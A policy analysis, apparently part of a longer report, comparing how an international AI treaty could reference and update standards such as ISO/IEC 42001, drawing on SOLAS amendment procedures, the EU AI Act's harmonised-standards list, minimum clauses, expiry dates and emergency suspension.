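The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, makes several separate codes binding, including the Polar Code for ships in Arctic and Antarctic waters, mandatory since 2017, and a newer code for ships that carry offshore workers. According to the UK government's *TS 21.2026 Amendments SOLAS 1974* (2026), the newer code applies "as may be amended", provided that every change goes through article VIII of SOLAS, the treaty's own amendment procedure. A change to the code therefore binds nobody until it has passed through that procedure, even though "as may be amended" sounds like a dynamic reference.

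The IMO writes these codes itself, so no outside committee is involved. But it handles ISO and IEC standards in much the same way, under the drafting guidelines in IMO (2001). If governments want an industry standard to be mandatory, the responsible IMO committee first adopts it by resolution, and later changes go through the convention's amendment procedure. If a standard appears only in a footnote, the footnote gives its edition, and the committee must approve a revised edition before the footnote changes.

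The IMO guidelines also address how governments can enforce a text written as advice, a problem that would arise with ISO/IEC 23894. If a mandatory text uses "should", the convention must state expressly that the text's requirements are mandatory.

### How tacit acceptance works

Amendments to older shipping treaties took effect only after a large share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted them. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 governments had to adopt a new convention to bring the changes in, and it made silence count as acceptance of amendments to most technical rules.

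i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces article VIII, which sets out these steps:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the amendment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. At least one-third of all parties must be present, and parties that do not belong to the IMO can take part.
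3. The parties have two years to object. The committee can set a different period by a two-thirds vote, but it has to be at least one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise, it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

Suppose SOLAS had 100 parties. If 34 attended the meeting and all of them voted, 23 could adopt an amendment, and it would then take 34 objections to stop it. Under the older two-thirds rule, 67 governments would have had to explicitly accept the amendment. A government that doesn't reply is now treated as accepting it, which was not the case under the older rule.

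The latest changes to the Polar Code followed this route. IMO's *Amendments to the International Code for Ships Operating in Polar Waters* (2023) cites article VIII as the procedure, and the committee adopted the changes on 8 June 2023. They extend rules on navigation and voyage planning to fishing vessels at least 24 metres long, larger private yachts and some smaller cargo ships. For example, these ships now need a satellite compass or an equivalent when sailing beyond 80 degrees latitude. IMO's *Polar Code* (2026) gives the changes' entry into force as 1 January 2026, almost 31 months after adoption.

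### Delay and divided duties

If an AI treaty copied article VIII, a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would take at least two years to bind the parties, even if a government proposed it on the day of publication. Circulation would take six months, the objection period would last a year, and entry into force would take another six months. On the earlier model's main assumptions, the rules in force would be 5.5 years old on average, compared with 3.5 years under a dynamic reference and 6.5 years under a static one that takes three years to update.

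The IMO's practice can add more delay. Under its *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), amendments normally take effect only once every four years, and the committee must adopt them at least 18 months before they take effect. *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025) gives the next date as 1 January 2028. An amendment adopted in June 2026 could take effect after 18 months, but one adopted a few weeks later would not normally take effect until 2032.

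The committee can depart from this cycle, as it did with the 2026 changes to the Polar Code, which fell between two of its dates. The guidance allows faster action after a serious accident or a near miss, for example. But the convention sets the 18-month minimum, so even an emergency amendment can't take effect sooner. By comparison, AI models went from beating the UK's small test network to beating its hardest one in less than eight months.

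Tacit acceptance can also leave the parties with different duties, because an objecting State stays under the old text. This seems rare in shipping. i-law's list of SOLAS amendments up to 2018 has more than 50 sets and shows only one objection, which the United Kingdom made in December 1993. One reason may be that other parties no longer have to recognise the objector's ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A State that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still recognise its certificates. Panama used such an exemption for one rule until January 1997.

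Objections could do more damage in an AI treaty. If one of 40 parties objected to a stricter edition of a standard, the other 39 would have the new duties, but the objector might be home to half of the leading developers. The other parties could refuse to recognise certificates from that country. That would hurt a developer that wanted to sell its models abroad, but it would not make an unreleased model safer.

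The second blocking threshold would also need care. No country registers close to half of the world's shipping tonnage, but the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI computing power. If an AI treaty counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block every amendment alone.

Negotiators could remove the right to opt out. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the phase-out schedule by a vote that binds all of them, including those that voted against the change. Every party then has the same duties, but some governments would probably refuse to join an AI treaty on those terms.

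### A public list of accepted editions

The EU keeps control of standards by listing them. Meeting a European standard, such as EN 18286, creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a listed standard on record-keeping would create no presumption about cybersecurity.

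As the European Commission explains, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a company's hiring software meets a listed standard, an inspector who doubts that the software is lawful has to show what is wrong with it.

The list names dated editions. When CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition, the old one keeps its legal effect until the Commission changes the list, and there is often a period when companies may use either edition. Each entry is therefore a static reference, but the Commission can replace it without changing the Act.

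A member state or the European Parliament can challenge an entry by arguing that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) gave the Parliament this right and replaced the differing objection procedures in older laws on products such as lifts and explosives with a single one. After consulting a committee of member states, the Commission can keep the standard off the list, list it with restrictions or remove it. The regulation's recitals encourage public authorities to take part while the standards bodies are still writing, to reduce the need for later objections.

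The EU also has an answer to a standards committee that fails to deliver. The Commission can write its own technical rules, known as common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* lists the conditions. The Commission must first have asked for a standard, and then one of these things must have happened:

- none of the European standards bodies accepted the request;
- they missed the deadline;
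- their standard does not comply with the request;
- it does too little to address concerns about fundamental rights.

The Official Journal must also contain no suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to list one within a reasonable period. According to *AI Act Documents*, the Commission must then consult an advisory forum and use the EU's examination procedure, in which member states vote on the draft. A company can use a different solution if it shows that it is at least equivalent.

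In an AI treaty, the Conference of the Parties could maintain the list and write the fallback rules. The Conference could act much faster than a SOLAS-style procedure allows, as the EU did when it gave EN 18286 legal effect about three months after adoption. But the European Commission is a permanent institution with staff, while a Conference might meet once a year. If publication dates fell at random, a new edition would wait six months on average just for the next meeting, unless the treaty set up a smaller committee to decide between meetings.

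The larger burden is reading every new edition, comparing it with the old one and checking the documents it cites. If the list contained ten standards, and each had a new edition and two amendments every five years, the treaty body would have to assess 30 texts in that time, or six a year. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission plans to assess the AI Act standards before they go out for public enquiry, which finds problems earlier but needs experts who can judge an unfinished draft.

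The voting rule determines how much protection a list gives. If the Conference decides by consensus, one government can keep an outdated edition on the list indefinitely. If it decides by simple majority, just over half of the parties can impose a new edition on the rest.

### Later editions that are at least as strict

A minimum clause accepts changes to a standard only if they don't weaken it below a set level. The IMO guidelines recommend this wording for equipment on ships: "equipment shall conform to performance standards not inferior to those adopted by the Organization". The Law of the Sea Convention sets a similar minimum for flag States' pollution rules. In an AI treaty, the clause could read: "Developers shall conform to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001 that is at least as strict as the 2023 edition." New editions would then apply automatically unless they were weaker than the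 2023 edition.

This works only if people can tell which edition is stricter. A precise test would be that every developer who conforms to the new edition necessarily conforms to the old one as well. If *C*(2023) is the set of developers that meet the 2023 edition and *C*(new) is the set that meet the new one, the condition is:

*C*(new) ⊆ *C*(2023)

A new edition that only adds requirements passes the test. But suppose the second edition requires developers to report serious incidents to governments and no longer requires impact assessments for systems they use only internally. A developer that doesn't report incidents could then meet the 2023 edition but not the new one, while a developer that skips an internal assessment could meet the new edition but not the 2023 one. Neither edition is at least as strict as the other, so the treaty would keep the 2023 text and not gain the reporting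 duty. Most revisions tighten some passages and relax others, so this test might reject nearly all of them.

A tribunal could instead ask whether the new edition is at least as strict overall. It would have to weigh incident reporting against internal assessments, and governments could disagree in good faith about the result. The treaty would need to say who makes the comparison, by what date, and which edition applies in the meantime.

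Another approach is to compare the editions requirement by requirement. Developers would follow the new edition plus any 2023 requirement that it had dropped or weakened. This would preserve every 2023 requirement, but no standards body would have published the combination, and commercial certifiers might not offer to audit it. Each further revision would make the combination harder to follow.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the second edition is much stricter than the first, and the third falls between them. The third edition passes if the baseline is the 2023 text but fails if it is the second edition. The fixed baseline lets SC 42 undo mistaken requirements added after 2023, but also good ones.

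A minimum clause does not protect governments from duties they consider excessive. An addition like ISO's climate change requirement would pass the strictness test, although it has little to do with the purpose of an AI treaty.

### Separating duties from methods

SOLAS makes its most important provisions the hardest to change. An amendment to its articles, or to the general rules on surveys and certificates in chapter I, needs express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and binds only those that accept it. Amendments to the technical chapters need only tacit acceptance. The Maritime Safety Committee can change the guidance in the Polar Code under its ordinary rules, and the IMO's secretariat can update footnotes that identify performance standards.

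An AI treaty could divide its content the same way, keeping duties and capability thresholds in its own text and referring dynamically to standards for test methods and vocabulary. Experts could then improve a test as soon as they found a flaw, without reopening the argument about what models may do.

However, a change of method can move the limit, as the tobacco case shows. As a precaution, independent testers could run the old and new methods on the same models. Suppose they test 20 models, and six exceed the treaty's threshold under the old method but only four under the new one. The new method might be more accurate, or it might be easier to pass. The treaty could keep the old method in force until the Conference has decided which is true. The comparison takes time and money, and testers need access to enough models near the threshold to reveal a difference.

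Definitions can have a similar effect. If a treaty applied to every "AI system" as defined in the latest edition of ISO/IEC 22989, a new edition with a narrower definition would release some developers from all their duties under the treaty. It is safer for the drafters to define the terms that decide who is covered in the treaty itself, and to use the ISO and IEC vocabulary for the rest.

Some provisions are hard to assign to either a static or a dynamic reference. For example, the number of attempts a model gets in a hacking test can determine whether it passes, even though that number looks like a technical detail. Parties would probably dispute such cases, so the treaty should specify which numbers only governments may change.

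### Expiry dates and emergency suspension

An expiry date forces governments to look at a reference again. Germany already does this with industry's security standards for critical infrastructure, since the official declaration that a standard is suitable lasts only two years. In a treaty, the important question is what happens on the expiry date if the parties can't agree:

- **The duty ends.** A government that dislikes the duty only has to prevent agreement.
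- **The old edition continues.** Developers are never without rules, but the date does little more than put the subject on the agenda.
- **A stricter fallback applies.** Developers and their governments have a strong reason to agree on a replacement, while governments that prefer the fallback have a reason to delay.

Expiry also makes planning harder. A developer that obtains a three-year certificate one year before the expiry date can't know whether the certificate will still count in its second year. And the treaty body has to make a decision at each expiry, even when the old edition is still good.

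Emergency suspension is for problems that can't wait for the expiry date. The EU can remove a harmonised standard from its list only after a consultation, and SOLAS amendments take at least 18 months to enter into force. An AI treaty could give a small council of parties a faster but temporary power: "The Council may suspend the application of a new edition for up to six months. The previous edition applies during the suspension." Only the full Conference could extend the suspension. The time limit matters because a council member might want to suspend a strict edition to help a company at home.

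Suspending a new edition helps only when the previous one is better. If a new kind of attack made every edition inadequate, going back to the old text would not help. The Council would then need the power to impose temporary rules of its own, which governments would be more reluctant to grant than the power to suspend.

### Five clauses and four events

To compare the designs, suppose an AI treaty with one of these clauses entered into force in 2028, and the same events followed whichever clause it had. The first clause refers to an "Article 20", which copies article VIII of SOLAS with its shortest time limits.

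1. **Treaty procedure:** "Developers shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, or to any text that the parties substitute for it under Article 20."
2. **List:** "Developers shall conform to the AI management standard on the Conference's list." The list starts with the 2023 edition, and the Conference may add a text of its own.
3. **Minimum:** "Developers shall conform to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001 that is at least as strict as the 2023 edition."
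4. **Split:** "Developers shall assess the impact of every frontier model before release, using the procedure in the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001."
5. **Expiry:** "Developers shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 until 31 December 2031, and after that to the text chosen by the Conference or, if it has chosen none, to Annex II."

The table shows which text binds the parties if, on 1 January 2030, ISO and IEC publish a stricter edition, publish a weaker one, or replace the standard with a document under a new number. It also covers a fourth case, in which ISO and IEC publish nothing because the national bodies are deadlocked.

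| Clause | Stricter edition | Weaker edition | New number | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treaty procedure | 2023 edition until at least 2032, then the new one if the parties adopt it, except for objectors | 2023 edition, unless the parties adopt the weaker one | 2023 edition until at least 2032, then the replacement if the parties adopt it, except for objectors | 2023 edition, unless the parties adopt their own text |
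| 2. List | 2023 edition until the Conference lists the new one | 2023 edition, unless the Conference lists the weaker one | 2023 edition until the Conference lists the replacement | 2023 edition, unless the Conference lists its own text |
| 3. Minimum | New edition at once | 2023 edition | Probably the 2023 edition, but a party could argue for the replacement | 2023 edition |
| 4. Split | The treaty's duty, with the new procedure at once | The treaty's duty, with the weaker procedure at once | The treaty's duty, with a dispute about the procedure | The treaty's duty, with the 2023 procedure |
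| 5. Expiry | 2023 edition until the end of 2031, then the Conference's choice or Annex II | The same | The same | The same |

Of the five clauses, only the split clause allows a weaker text to take effect automatically. Developers would still have to assess every frontier model, but the new procedure might be much less demanding. An emergency suspension clause would be most useful here, because the Council could restore the 2023 procedure while the Conference considered the change.

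Renumbering is a problem for the minimum and split clauses because both depend on the words "edition of ISO/IEC 42001". Extending the clauses to cover declared replacements would solve most of the problem, but under the minimum clause someone would still have to compare the replacement with the 2023 edition.

In a deadlock, the minimum and split clauses leave the parties waiting for SC 42. The other three clauses let governments write their own rule, but governments would need permission from ISO and IEC to reuse the standard's wording.

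Drafters can also combine parts of these designs, for example in a list that updates automatically unless enough governments object: "A new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 replaces the previous one on the list twelve months after publication, unless more than one-third of the parties object." Objections could block an edition only for all parties at once, so the parties would always have the same duties. The Conference would have to meet only about disputed editions. In the earlier model, a one-year wait gives rules that are 4.5 years old on average, a year newer than under the SOLAS procedure at its fastest. The main danger is that governments would overlook a weakened requirement. In a treaty with 40 parties, 14 would have to notice it and object within the year, and many of them might have nobody whose job is to read the new edition.
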